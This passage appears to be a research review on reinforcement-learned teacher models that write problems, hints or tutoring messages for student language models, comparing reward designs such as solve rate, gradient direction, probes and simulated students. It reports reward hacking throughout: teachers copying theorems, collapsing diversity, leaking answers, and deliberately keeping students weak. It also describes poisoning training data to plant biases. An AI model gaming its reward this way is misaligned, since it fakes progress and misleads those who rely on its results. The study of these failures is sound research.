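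### Wrong answers and varied questions

The useful problems were often wrong. Sundaram and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify samples from each teacher. They also measured diversity with a score that can be read as the effective number of different ideas in 128 problems.

| Problems from | Well posed | Correct answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
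| Teacher with intrinsic reward | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| Trained SOAR teacher | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) |
| Promotion problems | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

A third of the promotion problems had a fully correct answer, and just under two thirds were well posed (the paper gives both 63 and 64.6 per cent). During training, the problems changed from word problems and basic formulas to short, equation-heavy questions in algebra and calculus.

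A wrong answer plausibly does limited harm here. In a quarter of the promotion problems, the judge found sound reasoning with a mistake in the final calculation. Because the student began as a copy of the teacher, it may follow the same method and make the same mistake, and its reward then strengthens a method that works on other problems. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a problem's structure matters more than the correctness of its answer. But their evidence doesn't separate correctness from variety, since the teacher with the most correct answers also repeated itself the most. Training two students on the same questions, one with the errors corrected, would isolate the effect of correctness, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

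The teacher with the intrinsic reward received $1 - s$ for a problem with solve rate $s$ over 32 attempts, and nothing if all of them failed. By the earlier calculation for the bug-writing teacher, the expected reward is highest when the underlying solve rate is about 11 per cent. The teacher's reward rose smoothly while its problems became more and more alike. Students of one of the three teachers trained this way made little or no progress on any of the three benchmarks, though others wrote highly effective problems.

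Three teachers are too few to estimate how often such failures happen. None of the eight SOAR teachers failed this way, but if all eleven teachers were equally reliable and one failed by chance, it would be one of these three 27 per cent of the time. The fall in diversity is stronger evidence against the intrinsic reward because the gap is large.

The comparison also put the intrinsic teacher at a disadvantage. It had no penalty for repetition, which R-Zero and J-Zero both use. To match SOAR, it also received one average reward per set, although the solve rate gives a separate reward for each problem without extra computation. An intrinsic teacher with a repetition penalty and per-problem rewards might have kept more variety.

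### What the hard problems don't measure

A grounded reward rules out the tricks that Wei and colleagues described. Practising on a test that passes at random doesn't raise the student's score on real problems, so a SOAR teacher would get no reward for it.

The protection covers only what the real problems test. Suppose that one problem set raises the student's score from one hard problem in 64 to three, and that another does the same but reduces its accuracy on ordinary algebra from 90 to 80 per cent. The teacher's reward is 2/64, or about 0.03, for either set, and it would be higher for the harmful set if that set helped the student solve one more hard problem. The student could also learn false statements from badly posed problems without lowering the teacher's reward, as long as solving the hard problems doesn't depend on them. Sundaram and colleagues tested transfer only to other hard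 competition problems, which would not reveal damage of this kind.

The teacher may also be rewarded for something other than improving the student's mathematics. When the team selected the hard problems, the student had 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for each answer, so some problems may have counted as hard because the model ran out of room. Lu and colleagues measured this effect in gpt-oss-120b. In a subset of their problems that left out many of the easiest, the share that the model failed every time fell from 33.1 to 10.6 per cent when its token limit rose from 16,000 to 64,000. A SOAR teacher could therefore earn reward for problems that only taught the student to write shorter answers, and the reward alone wouldn't show whether the student had learned any new mathematics.

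### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Most of SOAR's cost comes from training 16 students per round. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces them with a calculation that predicts how a tiny amount of training on a problem would change the student. Let $g$ be the gradient of the student's loss on a verified solution to the new problem, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient of its loss on a set of reference problems. Training on the new problem moves the student's parameters a small step $\eta$ against $g$. To first order, the loss on the reference problems falls by

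$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

The dot product of a problem's gradient with $g_{\text{ref}}$ estimates the same quantity as the target prediction gain of Graves and colleagues. However, a problem with a large gradient can score well even if that gradient points mostly in another direction. With two parameters and $g_{\text{ref}}$ equal to (1, 0), a problem with gradient (0.8, 0.6) gets a product of 0.8, and one with gradient (2, 6) gets 2. *CompassPlay* therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients as the reward, which is 0.8 for the first problem and about 0.32 for the second. In a pair of runs that differed only in this choice, the one using the cosine did better by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics over the last quarter of training.

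In the main experiment, one 7-billion-parameter model both wrote and solved programming tasks, as in Absolute Zero. The reference was 32 mathematics problems with model solutions, which never appeared in the teacher's prompts. A task was eligible only if the student solved it in some attempts but not all, so the solve rate still acted as a filter.

| Teacher's reward | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
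|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 | |
| None, only the student trained | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Solve rate | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| Gradient direction | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

The two trained-teacher rows average three runs each, and the row without a teacher reward is a single run. The gradient reward was ahead on all eight tests behind these averages. When both methods were limited to 69 GPU-hours, its lead shrank to about one point in coding and 0.7 points in mathematics. The gain in mathematics is also less surprising than it looks, because the reward was directed towards mathematics from the start. Solve rate as the only reward added little, as in the bug-writing experiments of Wei and colleagues.

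The same work includes the only independent rerun of SOAR described here. Accuracy fell from 46.6 to 42.2 in coding and from 40.5 to 33.2 in mathematics, and the rerun used 109 GPU-hours. These results are weak evidence about whether SOAR works as designed. The rerun was a single run of 20 rounds, while the first promotion came around round 27 in the run that Sundaram and colleagues describe closely. It also used one shared network for both roles, a different student update and a different promotion rule. The rerun does confirm that each round takes a lot of compute and yields few distinct rewards, between two and four for 256 problems.

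A second experiment showed that the gradient reward can encourage copying. A teacher wrote conjectures for a student that proved theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. Each conjecture started from a theorem that the student had already proved, and that proof supplied the reference gradient. The surest way to match a theorem's gradient is to repeat the theorem, and the teacher learned to do this. By round 39, 77.5 per cent of the eligible conjectures in an audit were the original theorem with different names, and the share of near-copies later reached 96 per cent. Sundaram and colleagues had a related problem in early trials, when a teacher given sample questions often copied them.

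Multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording kept near-copies below 0.5 per cent from round 60 onwards. The teacher's student then proved as many target theorems in 93 rounds as a student with a solve-rate teacher proved in 150, using 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. However, each method ran only once, and by round 150 the two students had proved similar numbers of the 3,323 target theorems, 2,031 and 2,010 respectively. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty.

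*CompassPlay* predicts the student's improvement instead of measuring it. The prediction covers one small training step on a written solution, whereas the student learns by trial and error over many steps. The method needs reference solutions and a way to verify new ones, so it couldn't have rewarded the wrong but useful problems that SOAR found. Its advantage is that each eligible problem gets its own score. As before, the teacher is neither rewarded nor punished for effects outside the reference problems.

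Another way to avoid the inner loop is to let the student read a problem instead of training on it. In MagicBeanStalk, Lu and colleagues use strong language models to break a hard problem into easier ones. They keep the easier problems only if a student solves the hard one more often with those problems and their full solutions in its prompt. Further steps turn them into new problems of suitable difficulty. Training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics tests from 61.2 to 69.8, a gain of 8.6 points, compared with 5.8 for the best selection from existing problems. The check measures only how much the student benefits from reading the examples, which may not carry over to training. The strong models also don't learn from the outcome, so the check filters problems but doesn't reward a teacher.

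### Scoring problems with frozen models

For software repair, even one attempt by the student can take tens of minutes, so the solve rate is too slow to measure for use as a reward. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, measure solve rates only once, on a pool of generated tasks, and label as useful the tasks that the student solves in one, two or three of eight attempts. They then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts this label from the internal activations of a frozen language model as it processes the task. During the teacher's training, the probe's output is the reward and the student makes no attempts.

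The probes predicted poorly, with accuracies between 59 and 66 per cent where guessing gives 50, but they were still good enough to train a teacher on. For a student with 3 billion parameters, this training raised the share of the teacher's coding tasks in the target range from 10.1 to 20.0 per cent. A teacher rewarded based on real attempts reached only 14.0 per cent and used more than twice as many attempts. Wolf and colleagues describe the probe's signal as dense, and a graded score for every task may be easier to learn from than a yes or no.

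The teacher also narrowed its tasks to the kinds the probe scored highly. The most common topic, sorting, grew to 74 per cent of its tasks, against 32 per cent for the most common topic before training. Taking the lower score of two probes reduced this only to 69 per cent and lost some of the gain. The probe also represents a fixed student, while a real one improves and needs harder tasks. More fundamentally, the reward estimates difficulty without measuring the student's improvement or interacting with the student. The main results count tasks in the target range but don't show that a student learns more from them.

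*Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does train students on the resulting questions, but by on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and a stronger model gives its own probabilities for each next word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the stronger model's, so the questions don't need to come with answers. Sun and colleagues call the stronger model the teacher, but in this report the teacher is the program that learns to write the questions.

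It earns reward for questions on which the stronger model has something usable to offer. At each position $t$ in the student's answer, the score is

$$s_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right)\omega_t$$

where $\delta_t$ measures how much the two models disagree about the next word, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale, and $\omega_t$ is the share of the stronger model's probability that falls on words the student was already considering. If the student leans towards "add" and the stronger model towards "multiply", which was the student's second choice, the score is high. If the stronger model prefers a word that the student had hardly considered, the disagreement is just as large but the score is low, because the distillation step adjusts only the student's leading candidates. The reward adds up the scores, with corrections that discourage long answers and repetitive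 questions. The student and the stronger model both stay frozen while the teacher learns.

The table gives average scores over six tests per subject, each from three runs.

| Student and subject | Before | Questions from untrained teacher | Real questions | Questions from trained teacher | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 25.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | 38.8 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
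| R1-Distill-7B, mathematics | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding, larger stronger model | 28.7 | 29.5 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, coding | 19.7 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 32.0 |

Questions from trained teachers beat real questions in every row, and also beat real questions selected purely for large disagreement. The method depends on having a stronger model, and it passes on that model's mistakes along with its skills because it never checks answers against a correct one. The reward also doesn't measure how much of the disagreement the student will be able to close. Qwen3-4B learned less from the better of its two stronger models, even though the teacher had trained for that exact pairing of student and stronger model.

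As with the probe, the student that scores the questions stays fixed while the teacher learns. Sun and colleagues tried updating it by repeating the whole procedure with the improved student. The average score on three coding tests was 40.5 after the first round, 40.8 after the second and 41.0 after the third, so questions chosen for the original student had already produced nearly all of the gain.

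## Trained tutors with simulated and human students

A tutor rewarded for a student's correct answers can earn that reward most quickly by giving the answers away. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they trained a tutor in conversations with a simulated student. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of tutors built on language models, describes the result as a trade-off. Rewarding the tutor more for getting the problem solved made it leak more of the solution, while stricter demands on its teaching lowered the share of problems the student solved. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' method, PedagogicalRL, therefore adds judgments of leakage and helpfulness to the tutor's reward.

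Sakana AI's reinforcement-learned teachers (2025) write explanations instead of holding conversations. The teacher receives a problem with its correct solution and writes an explanation that connects the two. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the teacher's reward rises with the probability the student gives to the known solution. Because the student doesn't have to produce an answer, even a slightly better explanation changes the reward. Here too, the teacher could raise its reward by copying the solution into the explanation, so a second part of the reward penalises text that the student model would give a low probability if it had seen only the problem. If the answer is 42, an explanation that opens with 42 is penalised because nothing before it makes that number likely.

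### A lesson with Sherpa

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SHERPA*, leave the teacher's reward simple and build the demands for good teaching into the simulated student. Their teacher, a language model with 8 billion parameters, tutors a weaker one with 1.7 billion in competition mathematics. A lesson goes like this:

1. The teacher solves the problem in private. If three attempts all fail, training skips the problem.
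2. The teacher writes to the student, up to ten times, and can end the lesson early.
3. A language model checks each message twice, first for the final answer and then for whether the message suits this student's preferred kind of help.
4. If the message fails either check, it never reaches the student model. The teacher gets a scripted complaint instead, for example a request for a step-by-step plan.
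5. If the message passes, the student model reads it and replies.
6. The student then attempts the same problem eight times with the accepted part of the conversation in view, and eight times without it. The teacher's reward is the difference between the two success rates.

Xu and colleagues trained a teacher with four kinds of student and tested it with those four and three others. One kind accepts any approach, while others want, for example, a diagnosis of their last attempt, a comparison of two methods or a demonstration of exactly one step. The teacher has to infer a student's kind from its complaints.

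When simply told which kind of help to insist on, the student model played the role poorly. It complained in 65 per cent of its replies to unsuitable help, but in more than half of those it went on solving the problem anyway.

The student model never changes. Its score improves only because it can read the conversation during the test. Without the conversation, its average success rate is still 36 per cent. SOAR, by contrast, trains its students and rewards the teacher for their improvement on problems the teacher has never seen.

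### The shortcuts that remain

The first check blocks the final answer and any arithmetic that works out to it. If the answer is 7, the teacher can't write "7" or "10 − 3". It can write "x + 3 = 10", because the check deliberately allows partial solutions. A teacher could therefore do nearly all the work and leave the student only the last line. The check would also wrongly block the advice to divide both sides by 2 if the answer is 2.

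The second check makes one standard explanation for everyone a poor strategy. The teacher could still collect credit for messages that the student never saw, as long as the rest of the lesson went well. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues mask the rejected turns. The value of turn $t$ in lesson $i$ is

$$U_{i,t} = m_{i,t}\,R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the student's improvement after the lesson and $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for an accepted message and 0 for a rejected one. The teacher's update compares this value with the average for the same turn in other lessons on the same problem with the same kind of student.

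Suppose four lessons raise the success rate by 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the student's checks rejected the opening message of the first. The mask sets that message's reward to 0, so the four opening messages get rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The first reward is 0.25 below the average of the other three, so the teacher becomes less likely to open that way. Without the mask, it would be 0.25 above the average, and training would reinforce a message that did not contribute to the improvement.

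Subtracting the unaided score matters because of the mask, which gives rejected messages zero reward. Xu and colleagues note that the subtraction doesn't change which teaching policy is best, since the student is frozen and the teacher can't affect its unaided score. But without the subtraction, an accepted message in a useless lesson would get an average reward of 0.36 instead of zero, so the teacher would be rewarded just for passing the checks.

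### What Sherpa's teacher learned

The table shows simulated students' success rate after the lesson, averaged over the seven kinds of student, and the model's score on MathTutorBench. That score is the percentage of cases in which an automatic judge of teaching rates the model's reply above a human teacher's.

| Teacher | Students like those in training | Students built on Llama-3.1-8B | MathTutorBench |
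|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.6 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| PedagogicalRL | 52.7 | 38.5 | 63.2 |
| Sherpa, students without preferences | 52.0 | 33.1 | 73.4 |
| Sherpa, students who want subgoals | 68.2 | not reported | 67.0 |
| Sherpa, four kinds of student | 69.0 | 53.5 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, a strong general model | 70.1 | not reported | 72.4 |

Student improvement alone wasn't a sufficient training signal. The teacher trained on students without preferences did barely better than the untrained teacher with the usual students, and worse with students built on Llama. Training only on students who preferred each step tied to a subgoal produced a success rate that differed by only 0.8 points from training on four kinds of students, well within the variation between training runs (standard deviation 2 points). The advantage of varied students is clearer on MathTutorBench.

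Gains on unfamiliar preferences were uneven. Students who wanted to know why a step holds went from 54.4 to 77.1 per cent, while those who wanted a single demonstrated step went only from 47.8 to 51.8 per cent. The trained teacher was also worse at finding a student's first mistake, with 30.3 per cent correct on MathTutorBench against the untrained teacher's 37.1 per cent.

The mask mainly saved computation. After 500 updates, students of a teacher trained without it scored 58.6 per cent, compared with 59.5 per cent with it, but their lessons took 8.1 turns instead of 5.0. Explicit penalties for failing the checks made the results worse. A penalty of 0.25 left the students' scores unchanged but lowered the MathTutorBench score to 70.6, and a penalty of 0.5 lowered the students' scores to 57.5 per cent and the MathTutorBench score to 66.0.

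The trained teacher got fewer messages past the checks than the untrained one, 1.4 per lesson against 2.6. But its first accepted message raised the student's success rate by 24.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the untrained teacher's. It may have learned to explain the key idea well, or to write out most of the solution in one message. Either approach would earn the same reward, because the student is tested on the problem from the lesson and can reread the lesson during the test.

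### Choosing the next problem for high-school students

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested a teacher on people. It chooses the difficulty of the next practice problem in a Python course, while a separate chatbot answers questions. The teacher represents a student's mastery of a topic with three unknowns: the starting level, the highest level that practice could bring, and the speed of learning. It keeps many guesses about these values and a probability for each. For every problem it then does the following:

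1. It simulates many possible sequences of difficulty levels for the next few problems. With four levels, even five problems ahead means 1,024 sequences.
2. It picks the sequence with the best predicted performance and sets only the first problem in it.
3. A language model estimates how many serious attempts the student needed and how productive the student's conversation with the chatbot was.
4. The teacher raises the probability of the guesses that fit this evidence and plans again.

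The first guesses come from a survey and the student's work on earlier topics. The student model was fitted to data from real students in a pilot course the summer before. The teacher looks several problems ahead, but it maximises the improvement of this simulated student.

The trial ran for about five months in 2025 in ten Taipei high schools. Students were randomly assigned to get problems either chosen by this teacher or in a fixed order from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until the student had made a substantial effort. All students had to finish at least two problems at each of the three harder levels per topic. The outcome was a written exam without digital devices, so answers leaked during practice couldn't help directly.

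Chung and colleagues analysed 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or weren't comparable to the standard programme. Dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups. Students with personalised problems scored 0.156 standard deviations higher, or 0.150 after adjusting for background and school. That would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The unadjusted estimate has a standard error of 0.072, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.3. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that rests on general estimates of how much students learn in a year, which may not suit a first programming course.

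Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with personalised problems completed about as many problems as the other students, but spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra engagement accounted for nearly all of the effect. Engagement wasn't randomly assigned, though, so something else about the more engaged students may explain part of that effect.

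### Engagement without mastery

If engagement helps, designers might be tempted to reward the teacher for it directly, since a platform can measure it immediately. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) examines how often engagement comes without learning by counting the times a student answers correctly but the platform registers no rise in the student's mastery.

In logs from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform, 90,485 of 340,988 interactions (26.5 per cent) met this definition. In XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese mathematics platform, 6,269 of 199,605 did (3.1 per cent). Both counts come from students using existing platforms, without a trained teacher agent. These interactions weren't necessarily useless practice. A student's level may not rise after a correct answer because the student has already mastered the topic, or because the platform requires several more correct answers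 before raising it.

The two rates aren't directly comparable either. Junyi Academy has its own record of mastery, while Olukola and Rahimi estimated mastery in XES3G5M from the students' right and wrong answers. Such an estimate tends to rise after a right answer, which may be one reason for the lower rate.

The evidence on what a trained teacher would do with such a reward comes from simulation. In one test, an action that taught nothing earned a reward of 1.0 and teaching a concept earned 0.6. As expected from those values, a teacher rewarded only for engagement chose the useless action 93 per cent of the time. Olukola and Rahimi's own method restricts the teacher to concepts whose prerequisites the student has mastered and limits engagement without progress. With this method, the teacher chose the useless action 30 per cent of the time in the same test.

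In simulations based on the two datasets, the method raised mastery by 18.3 and 54.0 per cent per episode and lowered the engagement reward by 3.1 and 7.0 per cent. The second result deserves some caution because the engagement-only teacher's results in that simulation match those from a purely artificial environment to the last printed digit. This suggests that the real data had little influence on the simulation.

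### From simulated students to people

Sherpa's teaching carried over to simulated students built on other models. Xu and colleagues also showed 96 high-school teachers pairs of replies to a student who had asked for a particular kind of help, and had them judge which would teach better. They chose the trained model's reply in 728 of 960 judgments and the untrained model's in 187, with 45 ties. Some who preferred the untrained model found the trained model's explanations overwhelming. The study did not test whether either model helped human students learn mathematics.

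Real students may also react very differently from simulated ones. Sherpa's simulated student objects when the teacher reveals the answer, while people often ask for it. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) reports a live experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, which was shaped by people rather than by a reward. After a change to its instructions, Khanmigo gave away the final answer 85.5 per cent less often, but students' cognitive engagement, a measure of how actively they took part, fell by 18.1 per cent. The team thinks this was because more students kept asking for the answer. Training a teacher only on simulated students who dislike being told the answer would not have revealed this problem.

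Adak and colleagues also describe studies in which simulated students differed from real ones in their errors, how they talked and how they learned. A teacher trained and evaluated with the same simulated student can exploit these differences without anyone noticing.

There is even less evidence about lasting learning. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues classified, ten measured what people learned, and one tested transfer to new material or retention after a delay. They also cite Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found with a delayed test that immediate success and lasting learning don't always go together. Neither Sherpa's results nor the Taipei exam shows whether what students learn from trained teachers lasts. A frozen student model retains nothing after the conversation ends, and the Taipei students took their exam at the end of the course, so it doesn't show how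 much Python they would still know months later.

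## How far into the student's future the teacher's reward reaches

A teacher's reward depends only on what happens to the student before a cut-off time.

Two design choices set the cut-off. One is how long the designer waits before measuring the student. PAIRED's teacher gets its reward before the student has learned anything from the level, and SOAR's gets it after ten updates. The other is how much later rewards count when the teacher learns from an earlier choice. If $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, a reinforcement learner trains to raise

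$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ ranges from 0, where only the current round counts and the learner is myopic, to 1, where every later round counts in full.

### Rewards for the whole course

The longest reward horizon covers the student's entire training. Narvekar and Stone (2018), in *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained teachers with this horizon in what they call a curriculum Markov decision process. The state is the student's current policy, and the actions are a fixed list of tasks. The teacher's reward for each task is minus the time the student needs to learn it, and the process ends when the student reaches a set return on the target task. The total reward is therefore minus the student's total training time, so a task that doesn't improve the student's score on the target can still be worth setting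 if it shortens later training.

The experiments used a grid world with keys, locks and pits, where the teacher had ten easier tasks besides the target, and the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where it had 15 tasks in all. In both, students with a trained teacher reached the required return sooner than students that practised only the target. In the grid world, the teachers roughly matched an earlier method that needed extra information about the tasks. In Ms. Pac-Man, one version clearly beat an earlier curriculum method.

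Training on each task for five episodes at a time also worked. A teacher that plans over the whole course can keep training periods this short because it can set the task again if the student needs more practice. However, learning the teacher's policy can take significantly more experience than learning the target task from scratch.

| Teacher | When the reward comes | Later rewards that count towards a choice |
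|---|---|---|
| PAIRED, from Dennis and colleagues | After both agents play the level, before the student updates | None from later levels |
| Self-play SWE-RL | After eight repair attempts, before the student updates | None from later bugs |
| *CompassPlay* | At once, as a forecast of one small training step | None from later tasks |
| SOAR | After 10 updates on a set of 64 problems | None from later rounds |
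| Sherpa, from Xu and colleagues | After a lesson of up to ten messages | The result of the lesson |
| The level-building teacher of Li and colleagues | After each level | Those from the rest of the student's 50 levels |
| Reinforcement Teaching, from Lewandowski and colleagues | Every round until the student reaches a set score | Those from the rest of the student's training |
| Narvekar and Stone | After each task until the student reaches a set return | Those from the rest of the student's training |

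Because SOAR's student resets, the teacher's choice in one round can affect later rounds only through a promotion, which leaves the teacher less reward to earn. The teacher learns from each round separately, so it ignores this effect. A teacher trained on its total reward over all 200 rounds might do better by keeping its average gain just below the 0.01 that triggers a promotion.

### When foresight works against the student

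The next two examples use invented numbers and only illustrate the incentives. Suppose a teacher's reward in each of two rounds is the student's regret, and the teacher can choose between two levels. Level A is instructive, and the student's regret on it falls from 0.7 the first time to 0.3 the second. Level B is too hard for the student to learn from, so the regret is 0.6 both times.

If the teacher has to set the same level twice, level A earns a total of 1.0 and level B earns 1.2. A teacher that looks only at the first reward picks A, and the student learns, whereas one that adds up both rewards picks B, and the student learns nothing.

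If the teacher can switch levels, the outcome depends on whether the lesson from A also helps the student on B.

| Order of levels | Total if A doesn't help on B | Total if A cuts the regret on B to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, then B | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| B, then A | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| B, then B | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the middle column, foresight does no harm, because the teacher sets A once in either of the best orders. In the right-hand column, the myopic teacher sets A twice. The teacher with foresight sets B first and leaves the lesson, A, until the last round, when the student's improvement can no longer reduce the teacher's reward. Over ten rounds it would set B nine times and A once. This doesn't take much foresight. Setting B first earns $0.6 + 0.7\gamma$ and setting A twice earns $0.7 + 0.3\gamma$, so delaying A is better once $\gamma$ exceeds a quarter.

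The same amount of foresight helps when the reward is signed progress. Suppose a drill raises the student's score by 0.1 each round, while some groundwork adds nothing in round one but lets the student gain 0.5 from a harder task in round two. A myopic teacher sets the drill twice, for a total gain of 0.2. A teacher that counts later rewards sets the groundwork first if $0.5\gamma$ exceeds $0.1 + 0.1\gamma$, which again requires $\gamma$ above a quarter.

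Regret measures how far behind the student is, so its sum over a run grows with the time the student stays behind. If the best achievable score is fixed, the sum is the area between that score and the student's learning curve, which a good teacher should make as small as possible. Signed changes in the student's score add up to its total improvement, whereas absolute changes also reward losses and recoveries. Lengthening a teacher's horizon is therefore safe with some rewards and harmful with others. PAIRED's short horizon keeps its teacher from gaining by holding the student back.

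### One, eight or 96 steps of training

Few experiments vary only the horizon. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) do so in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, where a teacher rewrites Wikipedia articles and a small language model, GPT-2, trains on them. The student starts afresh each time. They deliberately chose strange goals to test how precisely training text can shape a model. In one experiment, the teacher's reward depended on whether training raised and lowered a patch of 42 of the student's weights in a pattern that draws the number 67.

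SOAR gives one reward to a whole set of problems. Thrush and colleagues instead give every text its own. Each text $i$ has a weight $w_i$ in the student's training, normally 1, and the reward is the effect that a slightly higher weight would have had on the final result:

$$r_i = \frac{\partial\, \Phi(\mathcal{A}(w, D))}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1}$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the student's training on the texts $D$, and $\Phi$ measures the result. The calculation traces the effect of each text back through all the training steps, so the text's reward reflects the student's learning without a separate training run for each one.

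One experiment compared teachers whose rewards looked 1, 8 or 96 steps ahead. Each teacher was tested by training a student for 96 steps, and all of them processed the same number of texts, about 3.9 million. Longer horizons tended to give steadier results, but the relationship was weak. Only the 96-step teacher drew the number perfectly, and it needed a second attempt with different articles. When the goal was to shrink a whole block of weights, the one-step teacher stopped improving early. The 96-step teacher also had an advantage because its reward horizon matched the length of the test.

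A theorem in the paper bounds how far this method can deviate from the exact objective. The bound includes a term that grows with $\sqrt{\eta T}$, where $\eta$ is the size of the student's training steps and $T$ is their number. Looking four times as far ahead doubles that term unless the steps get smaller. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments succeeded only with Adam. With plain gradient descent and a single step, the reward reduces to the product of two gradients that *CompassPlay* starts from, and that version failed on all of these goals. *CompassPlay* uses the cosine instead and has a less demanding aim, so this failure doesn't directly show that it would fail too.

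A long wait also makes it harder to tell what the teacher contributed. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), an AI teacher adjusts the hints that accompany mathematics problems for a student with 1.5 billion parameters, and keeps a record of its changes. After a large increase in hints, about 55 to 60 per cent of the problems that the student had always failed became solvable at least some of the time. But performance also rose where the teacher had left the hints alone, so part of the gain came from ordinary training. The teacher also checks the student's success without hints on 200 other problems, in case the student comes to depend on hints. Success with hints can be measured sooner, but it could keep rising while the student became unable to work alone, as happened to the advised students of Omidshafiei and colleagues.

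### Teaching a student something else

SOAR's teacher looks for problems that raise the student's score after training on them. A teacher can aim for any other measurable result in the same way. Thrush and colleagues also had a teacher encode a phone-scannable QR code in GPT-2's weights. This took 200 rounds of about 98,000 texts each, and they ran the experiment once. In the experiments with the number 67, the texts still read like normal paraphrases of Wikipedia. They warn that attackers could use the method to plant biases in models.

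The teacher in Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, is an attacker who wants the student to adopt a particular policy, $\pi_\dagger$. The attacker may alter the rewards in the student's environment or the effects of its actions, and wants to change as little as possible in order to avoid detection. For rewards, the problem is

$$\min_{\hat{R}} \lVert \hat{R} - \bar{R} \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi_\dagger) \ge \rho(\pi) + \epsilon \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi$$

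where $\bar{R}$ and $\hat{R}$ are the original and altered rewards, $\rho$ is the average reward per step in the altered environment, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. Ten states with four actions each allow over a million policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the 30 that differ from the target in a single state.

An attack that changes the student's rewards is always possible, and there are bounds on how much the rewards must change. For example, suppose that switching to another action in one state would raise the student's average reward by 0.02, and that the student would then be in that state a tenth of the time. To make the switch lower the average reward by a margin of 0.01 instead, the attacker can reduce the reward for that action by 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3. Attacks that change the effects of actions are harder and sometimes impossible.

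The attacker needs to know the environment but not the student's learning algorithm, as long as the student's average reward approaches the best achievable over time. Once the target policy is the best one, any such student ends up choosing it nearly always, so the attacker can plan for the distant future without predicting the steps in between. Teachers that only pick levels have a harder job, because the order of the levels and how fast the student learns both matter. *MERMAIDE* (2023), which studies a planner who pays to change a learner's rewards, gives the example of consumers choosing between clean and dirty goods. Real consumers may switch more slowly than simulated ones, so a plan that works in simulation can fail with people.

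### Selection among short-sighted teachers

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes foresight from the teacher's own training, but a second training process around it can restore foresight. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with learners that affect their own future data, though none of these learners was a teacher. They call an incentive hidden if a learner wouldn't act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

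In one test, the learner plays a game against its past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should defect because it ignores the next round's reward, and ordinary learners did defect.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. Many learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals the worst fifth are replaced by copies of the best fifth, whose learning rates are changed slightly at random. The learners were still myopic, but many now cooperated. Shorter intervals and larger populations made cooperation more common. A learner that cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it scores better at selection time and is copied. Cooperation emerged even when selection followed every round.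 With a different outer loop, which maximised the sum of recent rewards, it emerged only when the sum covered more than one round.

In a separate result without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs with $\gamma$ at 0. The learner tends to repeat its actions, so when it cooperated, it was usually rewarded for having cooperated before.

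The same could happen to teachers. In the two-level example with carry-over, suppose ten myopic teachers each have their own student, and after two rounds a designer copies the teachers that earned the most reward in the second round alone. A teacher that set A first can earn at most 0.3 in that round. A teacher that happened to set B first can earn 0.7, because its student is still weak. Selection favours the teachers that set B first, even though none of the teachers looks ahead.

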